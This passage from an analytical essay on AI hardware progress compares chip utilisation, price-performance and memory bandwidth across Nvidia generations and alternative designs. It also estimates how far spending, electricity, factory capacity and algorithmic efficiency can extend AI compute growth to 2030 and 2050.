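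This percentage, called utilisation, is the arithmetic a model needs divided by what the chips could have done at full speed in the same time. Data from Meta support Fu's figure for training. Nesov, an online commentator on AI computing, quotes Meta's report that each chip performed 390 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers while training the largest Llama 4 model. An H100 can do 1,979 trillion, so utilisation was just under 20%.

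DeepSeek published enough data to repeat the check. Its model uses 37 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) for each token, and training takes about six operations per parameter per token. Training on 14.8 trillion tokens therefore took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek used 2.66 million chip-hours, so each chip averaged 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, or 17% of its peak.

These percentages exaggerate the waste, though. When Meta trained Llama 3 with 16-bit numbers, it got about 400 trillion operations a second from the same type of chip, or 40% of the 16-bit peak. Moving to 8-bit numbers for Llama 4 doubled the peak but did not increase the actual speed. Llama 4 is harder to run efficiently because it sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, which requires the chips to exchange more data. Even so, the added 8-bit capacity is the kind of useless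 extra arithmetic that Dettmers complains about.

Running a trained model (inference) leaves even more of the chip idle. Each second, an H100 can read 3.35 trillion bytes from its memory and perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations, or about 295 operations per byte. But a 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes, and producing one token needs only two operations on it, a multiplication and an addition, so the chip performs just one operation per byte. A chip that serves one user therefore runs at about 0.3% of its peak. If it serves 30 users at once, it can use each parameter 30 times per read, and utilisation rises to about 10%.

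Fu and Dettmers largely describe the same problem, which is that the arithmetic circuits wait for data. They disagree about how much programmers can do about it.

Programmers have already got quite a lot more out of existing chips. SemiAnalysis' *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (2025) tracked the training of a GPT-3-sized model on H100s during 2024. Software updates alone raised utilisation from 34% to 54% with 16-bit numbers, and from 29.5% to 39.5% with 8-bit numbers. Fu also says, on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), that AI agents are now good enough to help write kernels, which should make further gains easier to find.

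But raising utilisation from 20% to 40% would double performance, and even 100% would only multiply it by five. Fu's tenfold gain would need full utilisation and another doubling from training with 4-bit numbers. At the recent rate of improvement in chips, a doubling equals 1.7 years of progress and a fivefold gain about four years. That is longer than Dettmers allows, but the gains from utilisation stop once software uses all the idle capacity.

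Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, is more optimistic. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, he argues that designing the model, the kernels and the chip together can combine several twofold gains into a hundredfold one. That would take between six and seven doublings. Some would come from changing the model and would count as better algorithms rather than better use of a chip.

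### What each generation of chips gained

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has estimated the performance per dollar of the AI chips sold in each quarter. It measures performance as operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so an operation on 4-bit numbers counts half as much as one on 8-bit numbers. Switching to shorter numbers therefore doesn't by itself raise a chip's measured performance.

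On this measure, performance per dollar grew by 49% a year after inflation from 2023 to 2025 (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), equivalent to doubling every 1.7 years. Growth was only about 6% a year until mid-2024, and then performance per dollar roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell.

The table lists Epoch AI's figures for individual chips alongside speeds and efficiencies from Nvidia's specifications. The GB200 and GB300 rows each describe a single Blackwell processor.

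| Chip | Year | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | 16-bit operations per joule (trillions) | Performance per dollar (H100 = 1) | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 21 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 16-bit circuits, high-bandwidth memory |
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | 0.42 | – | Tensor cores |
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 2.5 times the transistor density |
| H100 | 2022 | 989 | 1.4 | 1.00 | 1.5 times the density, 8-bit numbers, 75% more power |
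| GB200 | 2024 | 2,500 | 2.1 | 1.76 | Twice the silicon, 1.3 times the density, 4-bit numbers |
| GB300 | 2025 | 2,500 | 1.8 | 2.33 | 50% more 4-bit speed |

Performance per dollar did not peak in 2018. The GB300 offers about 3.6 times as much as the A100 of 2020. That is a doubling every 2.7 years, which is slower than the tenfold gain in the four years from the P100 to the A100. Dettmers would have been right to say that progress slowed once the biggest single improvements were in place.

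Energy efficiency follows a similar pattern. Tensor cores, introduced in 2017, raised it sixfold in a year. The next fivefold gain took seven years and came with the GB200, whose successor, the GB300, is slightly less efficient at 16 bits. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit efficiency of Nvidia's best chips grew by 55% a year between 2007 and 2025. Extending that average into the future means assuming that designers will keep finding improvements as useful as the tensor core.

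Shrinking transistors improved the A100 a lot and Blackwell much less. According to SemiAnalysis, a Blackwell processor has 208 billion transistors on about 1,600 square millimetres of silicon, compared with 80 billion on about 800 for the H100's generation. Blackwell is 2.5 times as fast as that generation at 16-bit arithmetic. Doubling the silicon accounts for a factor of two, and the remaining gain of about 26% is roughly what the higher transistor density would give.

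Performance per dollar rose by 76%, even though a chip with twice the silicon should cost more to make. Epoch AI's figures imply that a GB200 processor sells for only about 1.4 times as much as an H100 did in 2025. Nvidia can keep the increase this small because its chips sell for far more than they cost to make, so price-performance depends on its pricing as well as its engineering.

The step from the GB200 to the GB300 supports Dettmers's argument. DataCenterNews reports that Nvidia attributes the GB300's lead over the GB200 to 1.5 times the 4-bit performance and a circuit that computes attention, one part of the model, twice as fast. The peak speeds at 8 and 16 bits are unchanged. Epoch AI's correction for the length of numbers doesn't remove this gain, because Nvidia added circuits that work only at 4 bits.

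#### How short can the numbers get?

A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit number. Nvidia's 4-bit format represents 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. Each group of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scale factor, which lets the format cover a wider range. If the factor is 0.25, the positive values in that group become 0.125, 0.25, 0.375, 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1.5. Including the scale factor, each number takes up 4.5 bits on average.

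Halving the length of the numbers usually doubles the speed and halves the data a chip has to move. Four-bit numbers can be halved only twice more, to two bits and then one. Dettmers's experiments found that about four bits gave the best trade-off between a model's size and its accuracy, and he expects shorter numbers to improve speed or memory use only by making something else worse. Del Sozzo and colleagues also think it implausible that numbers can keep getting shorter. They calculate that "Huang's law", a popular measure of Nvidia's progress, gives nearly twice their own rate of improvement because it mixes 16-bit results with 4-bit ones.

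But the full gains from 4-bit numbers may take years to arrive. Nvidia introduced 8-bit floating-point circuits in 2022, but DeepSeek-V3, one of the first large models known to have used them for most of its training, did not come out until the end of 2024.

Designers also sacrifice performance in other uses to add AI features. Scientists who simulate weather or molecules need 64-bit numbers, but Del Sozzo and colleagues report that the 64-bit speed of Nvidia's best chips peaked with the H100 and has fallen since. A chart of AI performance therefore overstates how much computers in general have improved.

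#### Memory

Memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic, as Dettmers says. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best chips grew by 69% a year, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read and write data, grew by 30%. Bandwidth per dollar grew by only 5.6% a year before adjusting for inflation, which means it takes about 13 years to double. Memory also made up nearly two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

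This is the best evidence for Dettmers's argument. A buyer whose work depends on memory bandwidth has seen far less progress than the price-performance figures suggest. Programmers have made up part of the shortfall by using fewer bits per number and serving more users at once, but they can't extend either method indefinitely.

### Checking the forecast against 2026

Dettmers predicted that graphics processors would no longer improve meaningfully. Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, is the obvious test of that prediction. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter, though it had begun shipping the chips by the autumn. Epoch AI's figures for performance per dollar stop at the end of 2025, and no one has yet independently measured Rubin's.

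Nvidia's specifications suggest that Rubin will improve memory, the part Dettmers worries about most. In January 2026 the company announced memory bandwidth of 22 trillion bytes a second, compared with 8 trillion for the GB300. Dettmers expected better memory to bring some further speed. But if the price rises by much less than the bandwidth, his claim that the last significant generation of chips has already come will look wrong.

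Dettmers also predicted that scaling would last one or two more years, until the end of 2026 or 2027. It has continued through the first of those years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If performance per dollar kept growing by 49% a year, spending must have grown by about 68% a year. Better chips would then account for a little under half of the doublings in computing power. Dettmers is right that costs are rising exponentially, but they are rising much more slowly than they would for the same growth in computing power if chips had stopped improving.

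Fu argued that AI models are a lagging indicator of chip progress, because companies trained the models of 2025 on older hardware. A SemiAnalysis report from August 2025 supports this. It said nobody was yet using Blackwell's large racks for the biggest training runs, because the racks were unreliable and their software was immature. Disappointing models in 2025 would therefore have been poor evidence that Blackwell was a disappointing chip, and AI models kept improving in 2026.

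#### Why benchmarks show much larger gains

Some published comparisons make the newest chips look far better than the table does. Nvidia reports that Blackwell trained a 405-billion-parameter model up to 3.2 times as fast as the same number of chips from Hopper, the H100's generation. The claims for inference are larger. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) compared several generations, and according to a summary on SemiWiki, Blackwell's racks produce 9.7 to 65 times as many tokens per dollar as Hopper, depending on how quickly each user wants the answer. *New SemiAnalysis InferenceX Data Shows NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra Delivers up to 50x* (Eassa) uses the same benchmark to advertise Nvidia's chips. Artificial Analysis measures how many AI agents a system can serve per megawatt, and *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* (Mujtaba) reports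 a 20-fold lead on that test.

Blackwell's 16-bit peak is only 2.5 times as high as Hopper's, so the chip alone can't explain a 50-fold gain. Most of the rest comes from the way Nvidia connects the chips. A Hopper server joins eight processors with fast links, and a Blackwell rack joins 72. A large model made of many sub-networks fits badly on eight chips. When it is spread over 72, each chip holds fewer sub-networks and can serve more users each time it reads one from memory. Shorter number formats and newer software add to the gain. The size of the lead also depends on the response speed at which testers compare the systems, because Hopper falls far behind when users want fast answers.

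These gains are real for a company that runs such models, and they show that better rack design could still improve performance a lot in early 2026. But they were measured on a whole system doing one kind of work, so a forecaster who treats a 50-fold benchmark result as a 50-fold better chip, and extends the trend, will greatly overestimate how fast chips improve.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gave a broader figure in November 2026. It estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing power of the world's chips had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore do about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier. That gain fits Fu's claim that there was plenty of unused performance to find, but it is much smaller than 50-fold.

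### Specialised chips, packaging and light

Designers have other ways to improve computers without smaller transistors, and three of them are already on the market.

**Specialised chips** leave out whatever AI doesn't need. Google's TPU has a large grid of multipliers that pass data to their neighbours, so a number read from memory once can be used in many multiplications. Hennessy says such designs won because they do more arithmetic per memory access and use less energy on control circuits.

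Epoch AI puts Google's TPU v6e at 5.9 times the H100's performance per dollar and Amazon's Trainium2 at 4.4 times, both well ahead of Nvidia's GB300. But Google and Amazon design these chips for themselves, so Epoch AI counts what they pay their manufacturing partners, while for Nvidia it counts the sale price. Nvidia keeps about three-quarters of its revenue as gross profit, so at cost its chips would deliver about four times more performance per dollar, and the GB300 would overtake the TPU. The advantage of Google's and Amazon's chips may therefore come mostly from Nvidia's profit margin. Competition could reduce that margin and make computing several times cheaper without any advance in physics, but this gain could happen only once.

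Specialised chips are also the most mature of the alternatives. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of two million H100s.

**Advanced packaging** joins several pieces of silicon so that they work as one chip. The machines that print circuits can expose only about 860 square millimetres at a time, and Nvidia's H100 nearly fills that area. Blackwell, also from Nvidia, exceeds the limit by connecting two pieces of nearly that size with a very fast link.

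Smaller pieces also waste less silicon. Suppose a wafer has an average of one random defect per ten square centimetres. The share of chips without a defect is then e^(−area/10), or 45% for a chip of eight square centimetres and 67% for one of four. A manufacturer can test the small chips before joining them and use only those that work.

Packaging doesn't make transistors cheaper or remove heat. A GB300 gives off up to 1,400 watts from about 16 square centimetres of processor silicon. Putting a second processor of the same power on top would double the heat from the same area. This is one reason manufacturers stack memory, which runs cooler, more readily than processors. AMD has nevertheless sold AI chips with processors stacked on top of cache memory since 2023.

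**Optical links** connect chips with glass fibre instead of copper wire. Electrical signals in copper fade quickly at high data rates, so a link of more than a metre or two needs amplifiers that use a lot of power. Light in a fibre hardly fades over the length of a building. The newest version, co-packaged optics, shortens the electrical part of the path to a few centimetres or less by placing the device that converts between electrical signals and light beside the switch chip.

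Mujtaba's article links to a report that Nvidia's first switch of this kind saved the cloud company Lambda three kilowatts per rack. A rack of 72 Blackwell processors draws more than 100 kilowatts, so the saving is useful but small. Optical links let more chips work together, but they don't make the arithmetic inside each chip more efficient or speed up the chip's connection to its own memory.

### Computing where the data is

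A more radical answer to Dettmers is to stop moving the data. A memory cell can hold a parameter as an electrical conductance G, which is how easily it lets current through. If a circuit applies a voltage V, the current is G × V, so the cell has performed a multiplication. Wiring many cells to the same output adds their currents:

I = G₁V₁ + G₂V₂ + G₃V₃ + …

With voltages of 0.1 and 0.2 volts and conductances of 3 and 4 microsiemens, the output is 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 microamperes. A grid of such cells multiplies a table of parameters by a list of inputs in one step, without moving the parameters.

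IBM researchers built a chip with 64 of these grids in 2022, using a material that changes its conductance when heated. The chip performed up to 9.8 trillion 8-bit operations per joule, about 2.3 times the GB200's peak, although IBM made it with much older transistors. But it held only 4.2 million parameters, 256 × 256 in each grid. A model with 405 billion parameters would need almost 100,000 such chips.

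This chip also uses analogue computing, which represents numbers by continuous quantities such as currents. Analogue circuits save energy at low precision but lose that advantage at high precision. Heat adds random noise to every signal, and each extra bit of precision halves the error a circuit can tolerate, which takes about four times the energy when heat is the main source of noise. The conductances also drift over time, and rewriting the cells is slow, so the approach is better suited to running a model that rarely changes than to training one.

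Digital chips can also keep memory and arithmetic close together. IBM's NorthPole, a research chip from 2023, classified 25 times as many images per joule as a graphics processor built with similar transistors. But it has only about 0.2 gigabytes of memory, while a GB300 has 288. A large model therefore has to be spread over many NorthPole chips, with data again travelling between them.

Neuromorphic chips, which are modelled on the brain, go further. Their artificial neurons send short pulses only when there is something to signal, and a neuron that receives no pulses uses very little power. In 2024 Intel delivered Hala Point, a machine with 1.15 billion artificial neurons, to Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. Intel reported more than 15 trillion 8-bit operations per joule, about 3.6 times the GB200's peak, but measured this on a network with nine in ten connections removed.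 Today's leading models keep far more of their circuits busy at any moment, so they would lose much of the benefit. Nobody has trained a competitive large language model on such a machine.

In-memory, analogue and neuromorphic chips could all improve AI hardware within a lifetime. For now, their measured advantages come from small models or favourable tests, and Nvidia's ordinary chips improve by a similar factor every few years. A new design has to outperform chips that keep getting better, and programmers have to rewrite their software for it.

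### Why quantum computers are not a general replacement

A quantum computer stores information in quantum bits, each of which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. Fifty of them can be in a combination of about 10¹⁵ states at once, but measuring them gives only one result, not the results of 10¹⁵ parallel calculations. To be useful, a quantum algorithm must make the wrong answers cancel out, and researchers know how to do this for only some problems, such as factoring large numbers and simulating molecules.

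For a general search the gain is much smaller. To find one item among N, an ordinary computer has to check about N items, while a quantum computer needs about √N steps. Suppose a future quantum computer performs 100,000 reliable steps a second, and an ordinary system checks 10¹⁵ items a second. With 10²⁰ items, both take 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, and with fewer items the ordinary system is faster.

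Quantum computers are poorly suited to AI models for another reason. Running a model mostly involves reading billions of stored numbers and multiplying them. A quantum computer would have to load the same numbers, which can take as long as the calculation takes on an ordinary computer. Quantum computers may still help chipmakers indirectly, by simulating new materials for transistors and memory.

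## How long can computing power grow by building more chips?

Most of the recent growth in AI computing came from spending more on chips rather than from better chips, which is another reason to doubt that growth in computing depends on shrinking transistors. But money, electricity and factories are limited. At present growth rates, AI investment would pass 1% of world output in 2027, and AI chips would use 10% of the world's electricity by the early 2030s. Buying more chips could increase AI computing power up to about tenfold by 2030, but probably no more than about 35-fold by 2050.

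### How much of the growth came from quantity?

Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. Individual chips have improved far more slowly.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses data on 500 large AI computing sites that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. It measures how the leading sites grew, meaning those that ranked in the world's top ten when they opened.

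| Leading AI supercomputers | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Performance with 16-bit numbers | 2.5× |
| Number of chips | 1.6× |
| Performance per chip | 1.6× |
| Electrical power | 2.0× |
| Hardware cost, after inflation | 1.9× |
| Performance per watt | 1.34× |

The number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year, so they contributed equally to total performance, which grew about 2.5-fold a year and doubled every nine months. If chips had stopped improving and companies had kept adding them at the same pace, performance would have doubled every 18 months. Over five years, it would have grown about 10-fold instead of about 100-fold.

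This comparison overstates the contribution of better chips, because the newer chips also cost more and draw more power. Performance per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, and higher spending accounts for about 70% of the doublings. If chips had stopped improving but budgets had still grown 1.9-fold a year, companies could have bought 1.9 times as many chips each year as the year before, doubling performance every 13 months.

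*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates that investment in AI hardware grew about 2.5-fold a year over the past decade, while computing per dollar grew 1.5-fold. Spending therefore again accounts for about 70% of the growth in computing power. This estimate and the earlier one are not independent, since both use Epoch AI's data. For all AI chips sold since 2024, spending's share was lower, at a little over half.

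Training computation has grown faster than the machines' performance because companies also train for longer. Pilz and colleagues find that each year the performance of the largest company-owned machines tripled, counting the shorter number formats, and training runs became 1.4 times as long. Together these give the 4.2-fold annual growth in training computation that other researchers measured up to 2024. If runs kept getting longer at that rate, the largest would last 16 months by 2030. Epoch AI thinks companies are unlikely to train for more than a year, because they would miss better training methods invented in the meantime.

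AI developers have also taken a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025 while the world's total tripled. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a list of its research, gives the combined share of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in 2025 as 20–30%. Their combined computing power could therefore grow three- to fivefold if they took over the rest, but after that it could grow only as fast as the world's supply.

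### Money

According to Tom's Hardware, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than in 2025. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans. AI explains most of the increase, though some of the money goes to other things.

World output is about $120 trillion a year, so $725 billion is about 0.6% of it. Another year of 77% growth would bring the four companies' spending to nearly $1.3 trillion in 2027, just over 1% of world output. If spending kept growing at that rate, it would pass 10% in 2032, even if world output grew by 5% a year in cash terms. Investment of all kinds, including houses, roads and power stations, is currently about a quarter of world output. Growth in AI spending therefore has to slow by the early 2030s, unless AI has already made the world economy much larger.

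Growth in computing could slow sooner. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending by these four companies and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of the year. After that they would have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that computing can keep growing exponentially only if revenue grows fast enough to pay for it. If ten times as much computing brings in only twice the revenue, companies will eventually stop buying more.

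In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. But spending can't keep growing this fast. At the fourfold annual growth Epoch AI estimates, Anthropic's annual spending would reach about $640 billion after two more years, not far below what the four giants together planned to spend in 2026.

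### Electricity

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, about 1.6% of the world's annual total, which *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) puts at around 30,000 TWh. AI chips used only part of the 485 TWh. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), the world's AI chips had the combined computing power of more than 15 million H100s in January 2026 and needed over 10 gigawatts (GW).

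The date at which AI would use 10% of the world's electricity follows from four figures:

1. The world uses about 3,400 GW on average, and 10% of that is 340 GW.
2. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, and the total in use will settle at the same rate if this continues.
3. Performance per watt improves 1.34-fold a year, so AI's power use grows by 2.5/1.34, or about 1.9-fold.
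4. The world's electricity supply grows by about 3% a year.

Starting from 10 GW at the beginning of 2026, AI would reach 10% of world electricity supply around the end of 2031. If chips draw only half of their maximum power on average, the date moves to early 2033. If electricity use by all data centres instead keeps growing at 15% a year from 485 TWh, it would reach 10% in about 2041. The 2041 date is more believable, but it implies that the growth of AI computing will slow sharply.

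The delay in getting electricity is a bigger problem than the price. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI projected that the power supply for a large training run would cost about 40% as much as the chips by 2030, so a company that can afford the chips could probably afford the power. Epoch AI finds that companies can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years, but adding large amounts of gas or solar power takes three to five years, and the most recent American power stations above 3 GW took about five.

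Connecting to an existing power station can be slow too. Amazon signed a contract for up to 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant beside its data centre in Pennsylvania. Two electricity companies challenged the contract and tried to limit Amazon to 300 megawatts, arguing that the arrangement let it avoid paying its share of grid costs. Pilz and colleagues also expect permit problems, equipment shortages and local opposition at the largest sites. Companies can avoid some of these problems by spreading a training run over several sites, as Google and OpenAI have reportedly done.

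### Packaging, memory and factories

The supply of finished AI chips depends on processor silicon, high-bandwidth memory, and the advanced packaging that joins them. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's supply of this packaging and memory in 2025, but only about 12% of the advanced processor silicon.

Packaging and memory were therefore the tightest limits. When AI uses nearly all of a component, it can get more only if manufacturers make more. TSMC's packaging capacity rose from about 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 35,000–40,000 a year later and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, growing about 2.6-fold in the first year and 1.9-fold in the second. The market for high-bandwidth memory roughly doubled, from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025. Part of that increase may be higher prices, so the amount of memory may have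 grown less.

Processor silicon has been easier to get, because AI companies can outbid the makers of phones and laptops. But AI's share of advanced silicon is already 12%, so it can grow at most about eightfold. If AI's use of silicon grew 1.6-fold a year, as the number of chips in the leading supercomputers has, it would match the entire 2025 output of advanced silicon in four and a half years. Epoch AI expects factory capacity to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years. A new factory takes three to five years to build, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so the factories that will supply chips in 2030 are mostly under construction or already planned.

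### The forecast for 2030

In August 2024, Epoch AI published *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, the most detailed public study of these limits. It estimated the largest training run that each constraint would allow, and concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. That is about 10,000 times the computation OpenAI used for GPT-4, its leading model of 2023.

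| Constraint | Largest training run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Electricity at one site (1–5 GW) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Electricity across several US sites (2–45 GW) | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays inside the computer | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Electricity is the tightest limit. Epoch AI calculated the power needed by scaling up from Meta's Llama 3.1, whose training used 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and drew 27 MW. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much computation. Better chips should make it four times as efficient, 8-bit numbers should double that, and training for three times as long would cut the power needed to a third. Together these reduce the power by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much as Llama 3.1, or nearly 6 GW.

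The gain from 8-bit numbers is doubtful, since Meta got no extra speed from them with Llama 4. Without that gain, the run would need about 11 GW. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 4–16 GW for the largest run in 2030 and estimates that current efforts can probably support about 10 GW.

The delays in the last row arise because training happens in steps, and each step depends on the result of the one before. Adding chips lets a company process more data in each step, but beyond a certain point the extra data hardly improve the model. Splitting the same step among more chips gives each chip less to do, until the chips spend most of their time exchanging results. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that this problem starts at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a tenth of the 2030 target. It suggests that companies might avoid the problem by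 processing much more data per step, so reaching the target depends on whether this works.

Training runs have so far grown about as fast as the study forecast. The largest one Epoch AI knew of in spring 2026 was for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This is 25 times GPT-4's figure, which matches the fourfold annual growth the study assumed. Growth of about threefold a year from there would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030. Companies rarely publish these figures, so it is hard to tell whether training runs kept growing after Grok 4.

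AI data centres have kept growing. According to Epoch AI, the largest is now Colossus 2 in Memphis, with the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. If it ran at 40% of its 16-bit peak for 100 days, it would perform about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times as much as training Grok 4 took.

This growth has been expensive. Pilz and colleagues' trend implied that the leading site in June 2026 would match the performance of 500,000 H100s, draw 600 MW and cost $14 billion. In spring 2026, Epoch AI listed an Amazon site used by Anthropic that matched about 700,000 H100s, had 1,100 MW of power capacity and had cost $35 billion. Its performance was 40% above the trend, but its power capacity was more than 80% above it and its cost was two and a half times as high. However, the $35 billion probably includes the cost of buildings, which Pilz and colleagues left out.

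Growth also shows signs of slowing. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the computing power of the largest site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. The biggest planned data centre on its list, Meta's Hyperion, should match 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. That would mean doubling only about every ten months from mid-2026, although companies may have larger unannounced plans. Worldwide, Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold chips grew about sixfold in 2023 but only 2.5-fold a year since. Growth may have slowed further, but the evidence for this is not statistically significant, and buyers may just have been waiting for Nvidia's next chips.

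Epoch AI's later report, *AI in 2030*, still forecasts that growth will continue to 2030. It lists a loss of investor confidence, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible causes of a slowdown. An investor panic would stop the growth without contradicting the 2024 study, which was about what is technically possible.

### What if growth never slowed?

In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) calculate how long energy use could grow at a constant rate before it reached a physical limit. Their formula is t = k/r, where t is the time in years, r is the annual growth rate and k is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the limit to today's use. Waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to the temperature of boiling water at about 22,000 times today's energy use, so k is about 10 for that limit. Energy use would reach it in 1,000 years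 if it grew 1% a year, and in 67 years if it grew 15% a year.

The mathematics is right, but the 67-year figure depends on the starting point. Nachtrieb and Smith apply AI's 15% growth rate to all the energy that humanity uses, including fuel for cars and heating. If the 15% growth applied only to AI's electricity, starting from the 1.5% of world electricity they give for 2024, AI would reach the limit about 40 years later, beyond the lifetime of a child born today. Even the 1.5% appears too high for AI alone, since their chart shows data centres in general.

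They also expect AI to use as much electricity as everything else combined by about 2050. At their own growth rates of 15% a year for AI and 2% for other uses, this would happen nearer 2056.

The paper's weakest assumption is a constant growth rate. AI's power use is now growing much faster than 15% a year, and it can't keep growing even at 15% for a century. Nachtrieb and Smith list several things that could slow it, such as higher electricity prices and a shortage of training data, but their simulation leaves them all out and keeps the growth rate fixed. The paper shows that exponential growth must end, but it is a poor guide to when, because prices and construction delays would slow the growth long before waste heat did.

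### Data centres in orbit

Nachtrieb and Smith call solar power in space "the obvious next step". Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin, which would gain from the move to space. SpaceX has already applied for permission to launch satellites that would work as AI data centres.

In a suitable orbit, solar panels get sunlight almost all the time and don't need a grid connection. If they turn a quarter of the sunlight into electricity, generating a gigawatt takes about three square kilometres of panels. Cooling is difficult because there is no air or water to carry heat away, so the satellites must radiate it into space. At 27°C, a gigawatt of heat needs at least one square kilometre of radiators, even if they radiate from both sides.

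Putting data centres in orbit also wouldn't increase the supply of chips. The supercomputer that Pilz and colleagues project for 2030 would have $200 billion of hardware and a building that costs about $90 billion. Even if launches were free and the building cost nothing, putting the computer in orbit would save less than a third of the total. Orbital data centres might help companies that can't get electricity on the ground, but they probably wouldn't make computing much cheaper.

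### How many factors of ten are left?

If spending and power use keep growing at their present rates, the quantity of AI hardware will grow 8- to 12-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. A shortage of electricity could easily keep growth below that. The world adds about 100 GW of average supply a year, and AI would need more than half of that new supply until 2030.

The figure for 2050 depends on how much of the economy people are willing to spend on computing. The table sets generous ceilings and assumes that world output and electricity supply both double by then, as they would if they grew about 3% a year.

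| | AI in 2026 | Assumed ceiling in 2050 | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 0.6% of world output | 5% of an output twice as large | 17-fold |
| Electricity | About 20 GW, or 0.6% of supply | 10% of a supply twice as large | 34-fold |

On these assumptions, building more chips can increase computing power by between 1.2 and 1.5 factors of ten by 2050, with most of the increase coming before the early 2030s. An increase of two factors of ten would take about 30% of world output in 2050, more than the world's total investment today. AI might raise these limits by making the economy grow much faster or by running chip factories, as in the chip-production loop that Forethought describes. But a forecaster who counts on this to reach a singularity is assuming part of what the forecast is meant to show.

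Conventional silicon can probably become about 200 times as energy-efficient as the H100, so the electricity in the table could power several thousand times today's AI computing. But even if chips kept improving at their present rate, total computing power would grow more slowly once AI spending reached its ceiling and could rise only as fast as the economy, by about 3% a year. With performance per dollar still growing by 49% a year, computing power would double about every 19 months instead of every nine. If chips had stopped improving by then, it would take about 23 years to double. The end of transistor shrinking is therefore likely to matter much more in the 2030s and 2040s than it does now, because companies will no longer be able to make up for it by spending more.

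## How much hardware growth can better software replace?

AI developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. By the best-known estimate, the computation needed falls about threefold a year, much faster than Moore's law. If that pace continued after companies stopped adding and improving chips, effective compute would still double every seven or eight months. The pace might not continue, though, because many of the gains appear only in very large training runs.

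### How researchers measure a better method

To measure algorithmic efficiency, researchers choose a level of performance, find out how much computation the best method of each year needed to reach it, and fit a rate to the results. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI used the accuracy of AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012. They trained newer networks to the same accuracy and found that by 2019 this took only 1/44 of the computation. Efficiency had therefore doubled about five and a half times in seven years, or once every 15 to 16 months, which is about a 1.7-fold improvement a year. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) gives the doubling time as 16 months.

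Language models are harder to compare, because few early models performed as well as later ones. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, therefore fitted a formula to 231 models from 2012 to 2023:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is a model's error when it predicts text, N is its number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. To represent better methods, the researchers replaced N and D with "effective" values that grow by a fixed percentage each year, even if the real model and its data stay the same size. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so the two gains multiply. If effective N and D each double every 16 months, effective compute doubles every eight months.

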